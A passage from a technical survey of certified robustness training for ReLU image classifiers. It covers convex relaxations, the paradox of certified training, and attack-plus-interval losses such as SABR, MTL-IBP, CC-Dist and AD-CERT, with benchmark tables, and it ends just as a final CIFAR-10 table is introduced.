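For a unit $y = \max(0, w^\top x + b)$, let $p_i$ rise from 0 to 1 as $x_i$ moves from the end of its range at which $w_i x_i$ is smallest to the other end, and let $r_i$ be the total increase in $w_i x_i$ along the way. Let $s(I)$ be the value of $w^\top x + b$ when $p_i = 0$ for the inputs in a set $I$ and $p_i = 1$ for the others. The new upper bounds are

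$$y \;\le\; s(I)\,p_h + \sum_{i \in I} r_i\, p_i$$

with one inequality for every set $I$ and further input $h$ such that $s(I) \ge 0$ but $s(I \cup \{h\}) < 0$. Together with $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge w^\top x + b$, they give the tightest convex relaxation of a single unit whose inputs range over a box. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. However, an algorithm can find the most violated inequality in linear time, so a verifier needs to add only the useful ones.

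Multi-neuron relaxations instead constrain several ReLUs in a layer jointly. In the two-pixel network, such a relaxation can include the constraint $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$ directly. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared their method with kPoly, a multi-neuron verifier from 2019. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each verifier certified. The first two networks are fully connected MNIST networks with standard training, named by their depth and width. The third is an MNIST network trained with DiffAI, and the fourth is a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD.

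| Verifier | 6×100, radius 0.026 | 9×200, radius 0.015 | MNIST convolutional, 0.3 | CIFAR-10 convolutional, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 160 | 259 | 652 | 359 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 307 | 743 | 373 |
| New inequalities, bound propagation | 279 | 392 | 691 | 390 |
| New inequalities, linear program | 429 | 528 | 771 | 398 |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 736 | 399 |
| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

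Bound propagation with the new inequalities certified more images than the full linear program with the triangle relaxation on six of the seven networks in the study. On the 9×200 network, it took 57 seconds per image, while the linear program took 47 minutes. But on both fully connected networks, the best verifier certified little more than half of the images on which the attack had failed.

Branch and bound can close the gap completely, given enough time. It picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no triangle relaxation. For the two-pixel network, three cases are enough. If $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, then $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 \le 2$, so the margin is at least 1.5. If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, splitting on the second ReLU gives a bound of 1.5 in both subcases. All three bounds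 are therefore 1.5, which is the exact minimum margin.

Each split also excludes part of the ball, and a bound that ignores this is looser than necessary. β-CROWN, a 2021 verifier, brings the condition into bound propagation with a multiplier $\beta$. For the case in which the ReLU's input $\hat z$ is positive, the margin $m$ satisfies

$$\min_{x:\, \hat z(x) \ge 0} m(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0}\, \min_x \big[ m(x) - \beta\, \hat z(x) \big]$$

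Any $\beta \ge 0$ gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can look for a good one. This is the β in α,β-CROWN.

### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured the tightness and training success of five relaxations. To measure tightness, they applied each relaxation to the same MNIST network after standard training, plotted the share of certified images against the radius, and took the area under the curve. To measure training success, they trained a convolutional network with each relaxation and certified it at radius 0.3 with the same relaxation. One of the five, hBox, keeps exact linear relations between units except at unstable ReLUs, which it replaces with intervals.

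| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without a switch to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Ranking the relaxations by certified accuracy after training almost exactly reverses their ranking by tightness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 29.0% certified accuracy, while the tighter relaxations reached between 20.0% and 24.3%, and CROWN ran out of memory. The only exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where the CROWN-IBP bound reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

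Good solutions exist for the tighter relaxations. For example, hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it certifies at least as many images as IBP does with the weights that IBP training finds. Training with hBox nevertheless ended at worse weights, which suggests that its loss is harder to minimise.

### Discontinuous and sensitive bounds

Jovanović and colleagues proposed two properties to explain the difficulty. One is continuity, which means that a relaxation's output bounds change continuously with the network's weights. CROWN lacks this property even for a network with one ReLU. Suppose the output is $\max(0, x + w) + 1$, where the input $x$ and the only parameter $w$ both lie between −1 and 1. The lowest possible output is 1 for every $w$, and IBP computes this bound exactly.

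CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with one of two lines, depending on the ReLU's input range, which here runs from $w - 1$ to $w + 1$. If $w$ is slightly below 0, more of the range is negative, so CROWN uses the constant 0 and gets the correct bound of 1. If $w$ is slightly above 0, it uses the line $x + w$, which falls to $w - 1$, and the bound is $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ rises past 0. At $w = 0.1$, following the gradient raises $w$ and improves the bound slowly, but lowering $w$ to just below 0 would restore the bound to 1.

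Wong and Kolter's line has slope $(1+w)/2$, and the resulting bound is $(1 + w^2)/2$. It has no jumps, but it is curved, and in deep networks such curves become complicated. Sensitivity measures this. Move the first layer's weights by a step $\delta$ along the gradient and write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in $\delta$. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bounds are piecewise linear. For CROWN and Wong and Kolter's bound, the worst case in a network with $B+1$ hidden layers of $M$ units is

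$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$$

or 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 units. This is an upper limit, and actual loss surfaces may be much simpler. A high degree allows many local optima in which gradient descent can get stuck.

IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive. hBox is discontinuous because it switches from an interval to an exact relation when a unit becomes stable. Wong and Kolter's bound is continuous but sensitive, while CROWN and CROWN-IBP are discontinuous and sensitive.

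With only five relaxations, two yes-or-no properties could fit the ranking by chance. Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of discontinuities more directly by adding them to IBP. In one version, they widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which kept the bound continuous. In the others, the added width jumped between zero and that amount as the weights changed, which made the bounds tighter but discontinuous. With a maximum widening of 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% on MNIST, the version with the fewest jumps 81.8%, and the version with the most only 57.0%. With a maximum of 0.01, all versions certified about 86%. So discontinuities can harm training, but only if they are frequent and large enough, and a few can be worth accepting for a tighter bound.

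The group also tried to fix the existing relaxations. For example, always using the line $\hat z$ as the lower bound for an unstable ReLU stops CROWN from switching between two lines, but creates a new jump where the unit becomes inactive. Removing that jump makes the relaxation much looser. None of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

Lee and colleagues gave a related explanation in 2021, based on the smoothness of the loss surface, meaning how much the loss varies along the path training takes. Their theory assumes that the loss is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast it can change. Jovanović and colleagues pointed out that this assumption excludes hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP.

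### Smoothing the loss

If rough loss surfaces cause the paradox, smoothing them should help the tighter relaxations. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[ L(\theta + \eta) \big]$$

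The smoothed loss is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable as long as $L$ does not grow too fast. In the one-ReLU example, averaging turns the jump at $w = 0$ into a steep slope, so gradient descent near zero moves towards the better side. If the noise level $\sigma$ is too low, the local minima remain, and if it is too high, the loss becomes flat.

The average has to be estimated from samples. PGPE, a method from reinforcement learning, evaluates the loss at pairs of weights shifted in opposite random directions and estimates a gradient from the differences, without needing derivatives of the bound. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) takes less compute. It averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights, but it has no guarantee for discontinuous losses because an ordinary gradient doesn't reflect nearby jumps.

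The first experiments used a convolutional network with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. Balauca and colleagues certified all networks with MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with multi-neuron constraints. This removes a weakness of the earlier comparison, which had verified each network with the same relaxation used to train it.

| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
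|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 74.00% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 34.09% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 21.75% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat IBP in all four settings. But IBP with ordinary gradients was still the best method at both larger radii, and PGPE made IBP worse in all four settings. Unlike the others, the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained weights, which may explain some of CROWN's gain. In a separate MNIST run with CROWN bounds, 304 GPU-hours of PGPE raised the starting network's certified accuracy only from 94.02% to 94.19%.

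The RGS runs are easier to interpret because they used the same initialisation and schedule as ordinary training. The table shows certified accuracy for a larger network with three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 512 units.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 54.91% |

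Smoothing helped, but even without it CROWN was almost eight points ahead of IBP on CIFAR-10. The paradox therefore does not always occur at small radii. This agrees with the 2018 results, in which the convex outer bound kept up with IBP only at 2/255.

Smoothing did not remove the paradox at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS certified 25.25%, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised CROWN with RGS to 29.25%, barely above IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes so many units unstable that a network needs strong regularisation to be verifiable at all, and that IBP regularises more strongly than CROWN. If so, IBP works at these radii partly because it is loose, and a smoother loss would not be enough to make CROWN competitive.

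Tighter relaxations also require far more computation. On CIFAR-10, IBP trained the network with three convolutional layers in one hour on one GPU. CROWN with RGS took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 for all 160 epochs, and Balauca and colleagues estimated 48 GPU-hours per epoch for PGPE. RGS only doubles the computation, so CROWN is the main reason training takes so long. A wider version of the network reached 59.34% at 2/255 with RGS, three points more than the best interval-based method on the same design. The same interval-based method reached 63.24% on a seven-layer network, which was too large for CROWN training.

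### What a relaxation can bound exactly

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which functions a ReLU network can represent in a form that a given relaxation bounds exactly, meaning that the computed output range equals the true one for every box of inputs in the domain. They left training aside because even a perfect optimiser could not find such a network if none exists.

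In 2020 Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a compact domain and any error above zero, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds within that error of the function's true range on every box. Using intervals therefore does not rule out an accurate classifier that they can certify, although the network may have to be very large and training may not find it. In 2022 the same three researchers proved that zero error is not always possible. Even for a function as simple as $|x|$, no ReLU network has interval bounds that are exact on every box.

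For functions with a single input, tighter relaxations can do more. The results cover continuous piecewise linear functions and finite networks:

| Relaxation | Functions of one input that some network represents with exact bounds |
|---|---|
| Intervals | all monotone ones, but not all convex ones |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | all monotone and all convex ones |
| Triangle | all monotone and all convex ones, with many more networks to choose from |
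| Multi-neuron | all |

The triangle relaxation already fails with two inputs, on the maximum of two numbers. The obvious network computes $\max(x,y) = y + \max(0, x - y)$. On the unit square, $x - y$ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle's upper bound on the ReLU is $(x - y + 1)/2$. At $x = y = 1$, this gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the network's output, while the true maximum is 1.

Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network avoids this. For any network that computes the maximum, they find a small box centred on a point with $x = y$ in which every ReLU either is stable or switches exactly on the line $x = y$. In that box, they can replace the network with one linear term and a single ReLU of $x - y$ without loosening the triangle's bounds. Apart from scaling, this is the obvious network, whose bound is not exact. Since no relaxation in Salman and colleagues' framework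 is tighter than the triangle, the theorem applies to all of them.

It does not apply to the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which use the ranges of $x$ and $y$ separately. Since $x \le 1$, they give $\max(0, x-y) \le 1 - y$, so the upper bound on the maximum becomes exactly 1.

Multi-neuron relaxations can also give loose bounds. The strongest relaxation that handles one layer at a time encloses all the units of a layer in the smallest possible convex set. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that for any convex polytope of inputs and any error, however large, this relaxation's bound is off by at least that much for some ReLU network.

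Mao and colleagues give an example of a network whose first layers map the input square to a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, plus two spikes along the axes out to $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The remaining layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 on this set. The smallest convex set around it also contains $(1,1)$, where the value is 0. Any relaxation that passes only a convex set to the next layer must include that point, and scaling up the last layer's weights makes the resulting error as large as desired. Handling several layers jointly does not help in general. If a relaxation can jointly handle only a fixed share of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues insert layers that leave their input unchanged between the two parts of the network, until the relaxation can no longer handle layers from both parts together.

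Mao and colleagues also proved that for any ReLU network and any one convex polytope of inputs, there is an equivalent network for which the strongest layerwise relaxation is exact on that polytope. They contrast this with the triangle relaxation's failure on the maximum function, but the two theorems have different requirements, since Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box. On one fixed box, even interval bounds can be exact. If $h$ is the obvious network for the maximum on the unit square, then $1 - \max(0, 1 - h)$ computes the same function there, and its interval bounds are exactly 0 and 1. The construction by Mao and colleagues also clips the output at its true limits, which a verifier would have to know beforehand.

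Mao and colleagues' case study of the maximum is stronger evidence for a real difference. The network $y + \max(0, x-y)$ needs no clipping if the relaxation constrains the ReLU's output jointly with all of the layer's inputs. They suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations could therefore work better than training with the triangle relaxation, but leave practical algorithms to future work. Multi-neuron relaxations need even more computation than CROWN, and their effect on the loss surface is unknown.

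## Combining attacks with interval bounds, 2020 to 2026

Interval training works at large radii partly because it regularises strongly, but this also lowers clean accuracy. Tighter relaxations regularise less but are harder to optimise. Since 2020, several methods have avoided choosing between the two by training on a loss that need not be an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

An attack gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and IBP gives an upper limit. Let $m(x')$ be the vector of margins between the correct class and the others at $x'$, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the image that an attack finds, and let $\underline m$ contain IBP's lower bounds on the margins over the whole ball. Then

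$$L\big(-m(x_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(-m(x'),\, y\big) \;\le\; L\big(-\underline m,\, y\big)$$

Adversarial training minimises the left side and produces networks that are very hard to verify, while IBP training minimises the right side. A loss between the two still limits the width of the intervals but does not force them to be narrow enough for IBP alone to certify the network.

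Such a loss can be low even if the ball contains an adversarial example, so a low loss does not prove robustness. A stronger verifier, usually branch and bound, provides the proof after training. At small radii, it certifies many more images than fast bounds do. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published results for MTL-IBP, one of the methods described below. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, fast bounds certified 51.35% of the images and branch and bound certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

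### Attacks on hidden values

COLT, the layer-by-layer method from 2020, already ran its attacks on hidden values, inside a zonotope, instead of on the images themselves.

TAPS, from 2023, does something similar with intervals. The error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth, as Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) point out in *CTBENCH*, so TAPS uses intervals only for the first part of the network. They produce a box $[l, u]$ that contains the hidden values for every image in the ball. PGD then searches this box for the values $v$ that minimise each margin at the output:

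$$\hat m_j = \min_{l \le v \le u} m_j(v)$$

where $m_j(v)$ is the margin over class $j$ that the second part of the network computes from $v$. The box is too large, which makes the estimate too low, but PGD may miss the true minimum, which makes it too high. These errors partly cancel, and the result can lie on either side of the true worst margin. TAPS also connects the gradient of the attack to that of the intervals, so training can adjust the first part of the network in response to what the attack finds. It needs a separate attack for every wrong class, which takes a lot of computation on a dataset with 200 classes.

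### Smaller boxes

SABR, published by Müller and colleagues in 2023, runs IBP through the whole network but starts from a smaller box. PGD first finds a harmful image $x_{\text{adv}}$. SABR then places a box of radius $\tau\epsilon$ around the point $x_\tau$ closest to $x_{\text{adv}}$ for which the small box still fits inside the original ball. The loss is

$$L\big(-\underline m(x_\tau, \tau\epsilon),\, y\big)$$

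where $\underline m(x_\tau, \tau\epsilon)$ contains the interval bounds over the small box. With $\tau = 0$ the box shrinks to the attacked image, and with $\tau = 1$ it is the full ball.

The two-pixel network from the 2017 method has a true worst margin of 1.5 at radius 1, and an interval bound of −0.5. Suppose the attack finds the image $(1, 0)$, where the margin is 1.5. SABR centres its box at $(1-\tau, 0)$. Each hidden input is then at most $(1-\tau) + 2\tau = 1 + \tau$, so the bound on the margin is

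$$3.5 - 2(1+\tau) = 1.5 - 2\tau$$

For $\tau = 0.1$ this gives 1.3, which is much closer to the true value than −0.5. However, it is not guaranteed to be a valid bound, because a worse image could lie outside the small box.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR weakens the regularisation further by shrinking the intervals at every ReLU by a constant factor. STAPS uses SABR's small box as the input to TAPS.

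### Mixing the two limits directly

In 2024, De Palma and colleagues showed that simple weighted averages work at least as well as these constructions. CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes the loss:

$$L\big(-[(1-\alpha)\, m(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \underline m],\, y\big)$$

MTL-IBP computes both losses and averages those:

$$(1-\alpha)\, L\big(-m(x_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big) + \alpha\, L\big(-\underline m,\, y\big)$$

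Both losses equal the adversarial training loss at $\alpha = 0$ and rise continuously to the IBP loss at $\alpha = 1$. De Palma and colleagues call a loss with these properties expressive, and SABR's loss is expressive too.

In the two-pixel network, CC-IBP uses the margin $1.5 - 2\alpha$, the same as SABR with $\tau = \alpha$. Its cross-entropy rises from 0.20 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.97 at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, CC-IBP gives 0.47 and MTL-IBP gives 0.59. MTL-IBP's loss is never below CC-IBP's at the same $\alpha$, because cross-entropy is convex and MTL-IBP averages the two losses, while CC-IBP takes the loss at the average margin.

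The best weight is often small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used $\alpha = 0.01$ for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and $\alpha = 0.5$ at 8/255. A weight of 1% can still have a large effect because interval bounds on a deep network can be very loose. For example, if the attacked margin is 3 and the interval bound is −200, CC-IBP with $\alpha = 0.01$ uses a margin of 0.97.

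Lowering $\alpha$ raises clean accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy at first, because the network becomes more accurate, but below some point the network becomes too hard to verify. Earlier work often stopped lowering $\alpha$ too soon. On ImageNet reduced to 64×64 pixels, De Palma lowered $\alpha$ for CC-IBP from 0.05 to 0.005 and reached 25.94% clean and 13.69% certified accuracy. The best result in the 2024 paper, from a third loss of the same family, was 22.73% clean and 13.30% certified accuracy.

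The attack can be weak. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP use a single gradient step in most settings. Mao and colleagues found that far fewer ReLUs switch within the ball in networks with certified training than in adversarially trained ones. This makes the loss smoother and probably explains why one step is enough. The exception is again CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where De Palma used eight steps and let the attack search a ball 2.1 times as large as the original. An image found outside the original ball can have a higher loss than any image inside it, so the attack's loss at this setting is not strictly a lower limit on the worst loss within the original ball.

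### Equal tuning in CTBench

Papers on these methods usually quoted earlier results instead of reproducing them, even though verifiers, time limits and training schedules differed between papers. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, CTBench. They systematically tuned each method, used it to train the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, and verified every network with MN-BaB.

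They also fixed two problems with batch normalisation in earlier code. Some implementations split a large batch into parts and normalised each part separately, so the effective batch was smaller than intended. Others normalised the attacked images with running averages but the clean ones with the current batch's statistics, so the two parts of the loss applied to slightly different networks.

The table shows certified accuracy as first published and after retraining in CTBench. The published figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP come from the improved versions of 2020 and 2021.

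| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% → 55.99% | 34.97% → 35.28% | 17.87% → 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% → 57.11% | 33.38% → 32.59% | 17.93% → 22.14% |
| SABR | 62.84% → 63.61% | 35.13% → 35.34% | 20.46% → 20.96% |
| TAPS | 61.56% → 61.27% | 35.10% → 35.25% | 20.82% → 21.58% |
| STAPS | 62.98% → 64.21% | 34.65% → 35.11% | 22.16% → 22.31% |
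| MTL-IBP | 63.24% → 64.41% | 35.44% → 35.41% | 26.09% → 27.73% |

The order of the methods at 2/255 did not change, and mixing in attacks still gained more than eight points over IBP. At 8/255, however, the best method's lead over IBP shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13, and IBP overtook TAPS. On TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP moved ahead of both SABR and TAPS. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP certified 93.80%, more than SABR and only 0.15 points less than TAPS, the best method.

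The newer methods do keep an advantage in clean accuracy at 8/255, where MTL-IBP reached 54.28% and IBP 48.51%.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether weaker regularisation explains the gains. They estimated how close each network's interval bounds were to the best possible bounds, using a local linear approximation of it. Tight intervals indicate strong regularisation. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose steadily as the intervals became looser, and the networks with the highest certified accuracy had intervals that were far from tight. At the larger radii the relation was not clear, and networks with similarly tight intervals differed considerably in certified accuracy.

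On MNIST at radius 0.1, the networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active ReLUs than the IBP network, but higher clean and certified accuracy. This complicates Shi and colleagues' view that too many inactive ReLUs harm a network. At radius 0.3, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks had more active ReLUs than the IBP network.

The six methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six networks failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been close to zero. Some images therefore seem hard for all these methods, which limits the possible gain from combining the networks by voting.

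### Comparing methods at more than one setting

CTBench still reported one setting per method, which is a problem because $\alpha$ and similar parameters trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. At 2/255, for example, CTBench raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy by 1.17 points over the original paper, but clean accuracy fell from 80.11% to 78.82%, so neither result is better on both measures.

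Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare Pareto fronts instead. A setting is on a method's Pareto front if no other setting does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. They searched for these fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting. For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 trials, varying the learning rate, warm-up length, training radius and attack as well as the mixing weight. They used fast bounds in place of branch and bound during the search, then verified a selection of the best networks with α,β-CROWN.

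Older methods improved considerably. CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, up from 67.60% and 57.11% in CTBench. The search selected settings that kept CROWN-IBP's linear bound at 2/255 and switched almost entirely to intervals at 8/255, much as Zhang and colleagues had done in 2019. Both IBP and CROWN-IBP also did better with some of the ordinary loss on clean images, which later work had dropped.

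At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP contributed to the combined front. SABR was better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP achieved the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed, and the differences were small. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP and CROWN-IBP are strongest there when clean accuracy has priority, but their tabulated examples do not fit this conclusion well. SABR beats CROWN-IBP on both clean accuracy (56.06% to 55.11%) and certified accuracy (34.26% to 33.77%), while IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the table, 35.35%.

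The TinyImageNet results changed most. MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean accuracy, about four points more than in CTBench, and 30.67% certified accuracy, about three points more. SABR's certified accuracy rose from 20.96% to 28.86%, and its clean accuracy by ten points. Much of the apparent difference between these two methods therefore came from tuning.

Many published figures are probably too high, because the field usually tunes on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did so in their main comparison, then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, the new front was worse than the old one at every point for every method. Setting images aside may also have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop.

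Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected networks with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to half a percentage point. They disregard differences smaller than that. By this standard, CTBench's certified accuracies at 8/255 show no meaningful differences between IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP.

Full verification of the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, but a limit of 100 seconds gave the same front in 227 hours. Kaulen and colleagues suggest aiming for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the time limit to certify a few more images.

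### Learning from an empirically robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are much more accurate than certified ones, but verifiers can prove little about their robustness. Two methods from 2026 are designed to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher.

De Palma published CC-Dist in February 2026. The method trains a student network to match a teacher network's features, which are the values just before the last linear layer. The teacher has the same seven-layer design as the student and is first trained against a ten-step PGD attack, then kept fixed.

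Let $t$ be the teacher's features at the clean image and $h(x_{\text{adv}})$ the student's features at the attacked one. IBP also gives limits $\underline h$ and $\overline h$ on the student's features over the whole ball. CC-Dist mixes these in the same way as CC-IBP mixes margins:

$$\underline h^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \underline h, \qquad \overline h^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \overline h$$

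The distillation loss takes the end of each mixed interval that is further from the teacher's value:

$$R_\alpha = \sum_i \max\big\{ (\underline h^\alpha_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline h^\alpha_i - t_i)^2 \big\}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the squared distance between the student's attacked features and the teacher's clean ones. At $\alpha = 1$ it is an upper bound on that distance over all images in the ball. Training minimises the CC-IBP loss plus $5R_\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the number of features. Because the last layer is linear, CC-IBP's mixed margins can be calculated from the same mixed feature intervals as $R_\alpha$.

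Averaged over six runs, CC-Dist improved clean accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points over CC-IBP on each of the four benchmarks. Certified accuracy rose by about a point on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, by half a point on the reduced ImageNet, and hardly at all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Distillation also raised the clean accuracy of SABR and MTL-IBP by nearly two points at 2/255, but gave no clear benefit to either at 8/255.

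The students are far easier to certify than their teachers. At 2/255, the teacher had 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. But the OVAL verifier, which uses branch and bound, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the teacher, compared with 64.4% for the student. The student's clean accuracy was almost seven points lower than the teacher's. At 8/255 the difference was 23 points, so most of the teacher's advantage did not transfer to the student.

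De Palma's ablations at 2/255 show which parts of the method matter. These are single runs.

| Variant | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP without a teacher | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Teacher with standard training | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| Teacher's features taken at the attacked image | 81.39% | 64.15% |
| Imitating an earlier layer | 80.84% | 63.11% |
| Imitating the logits | 80.61% | 63.65% |

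A teacher with standard training improves clean accuracy just as much, but leaves certified accuracy lower than training with no teacher. On TinyImageNet, a residual-network teacher produced a worse student than the seven-layer teacher did, even though the residual network had higher clean accuracy and was more robust under PGD. It had, however, trained for fewer epochs.

### AD-CERT

Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, presented a simpler loss in June 2026 and revised the paper in October. Their method, AD-CERT, uses the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. With $P_t(x)$ for the teacher's probabilities at the clean image and $P_s(x_{\text{adv}})$ for the student's at the attacked one, the loss is

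$$(1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L\big(-\underline m,\, y\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. AD-CERT is therefore MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label in the adversarial part. The gradient of the KL term with respect to the student's logits is $P_s(x_{\text{adv}}) - P_t(x)$.

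With ordinary labels, the adversarial loss keeps falling as the correct logit's margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. With a teacher, the best margin between classes $i$ and $j$ is $\log(P_{t,i}/P_{t,j})$. If the teacher gives 70% to cat and 20% to dog, the student's ideal margin is $\log 3.5$, or about 1.25. Melis and colleagues suggest that these finite targets make training smoother. The KL term is not strictly a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss.

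The teachers are again adversarially trained seven-layer networks, most of them released with CTBench. Each table cell shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The figures for CC-IBP and CC-Dist are De Palma's six-run averages, verified with OVAL, while the AD-CERT figures are from single runs verified with α,β-CROWN.

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
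| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% | not tested |

CC-Dist has the higher clean accuracy and AD-CERT the higher certified accuracy on all three benchmarks they share, so neither is better overall.

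Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, with the same teacher and verifier as AD-CERT, and report that AD-CERT's certified accuracy was up to 5.40 points higher. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where their version of CC-Dist certified only 59.80%. De Palma had reported an average of 64.43% for the same method and radius, so most of the gap probably reflects a poorly matched teacher or settings. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could help CC-Dist. Their comparison at 8/255 is more convincing because AD-CERT certified 0.8 to 1.5 points more than CC-Dist with each of the four teachers they tried.

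In their ablation at 8/255, the robust teacher matters less than in De Palma's. Replacing it with a standard-trained teacher lowered certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%, still above the 34.80% they measured for CC-IBP. About half of AD-CERT's gain over CC-IBP therefore does not depend on a robust teacher. Feeding the attacked image to the teacher as well was worse, with 51.79% clean and 35.03% certified accuracy.

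Better tuning alone can match some of these gains. Kaulen and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP without a teacher, and their TinyImageNet network certified 30.67%, about two and a half points more than AD-CERT at nearly the same clean accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, their IBP network certified 94.00% and AD-CERT 93.98%. No one has tuned the distillation methods in the same way, so it is unclear how much a teacher adds to a well-tuned method.

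### Results on CIFAR-10 by year

The last table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Verifiers improved along with the training methods, so a rise from one row to the next may come from either. If a row names a group, that group retrained an existing method. CC-Dist's figures are averages over six runs.

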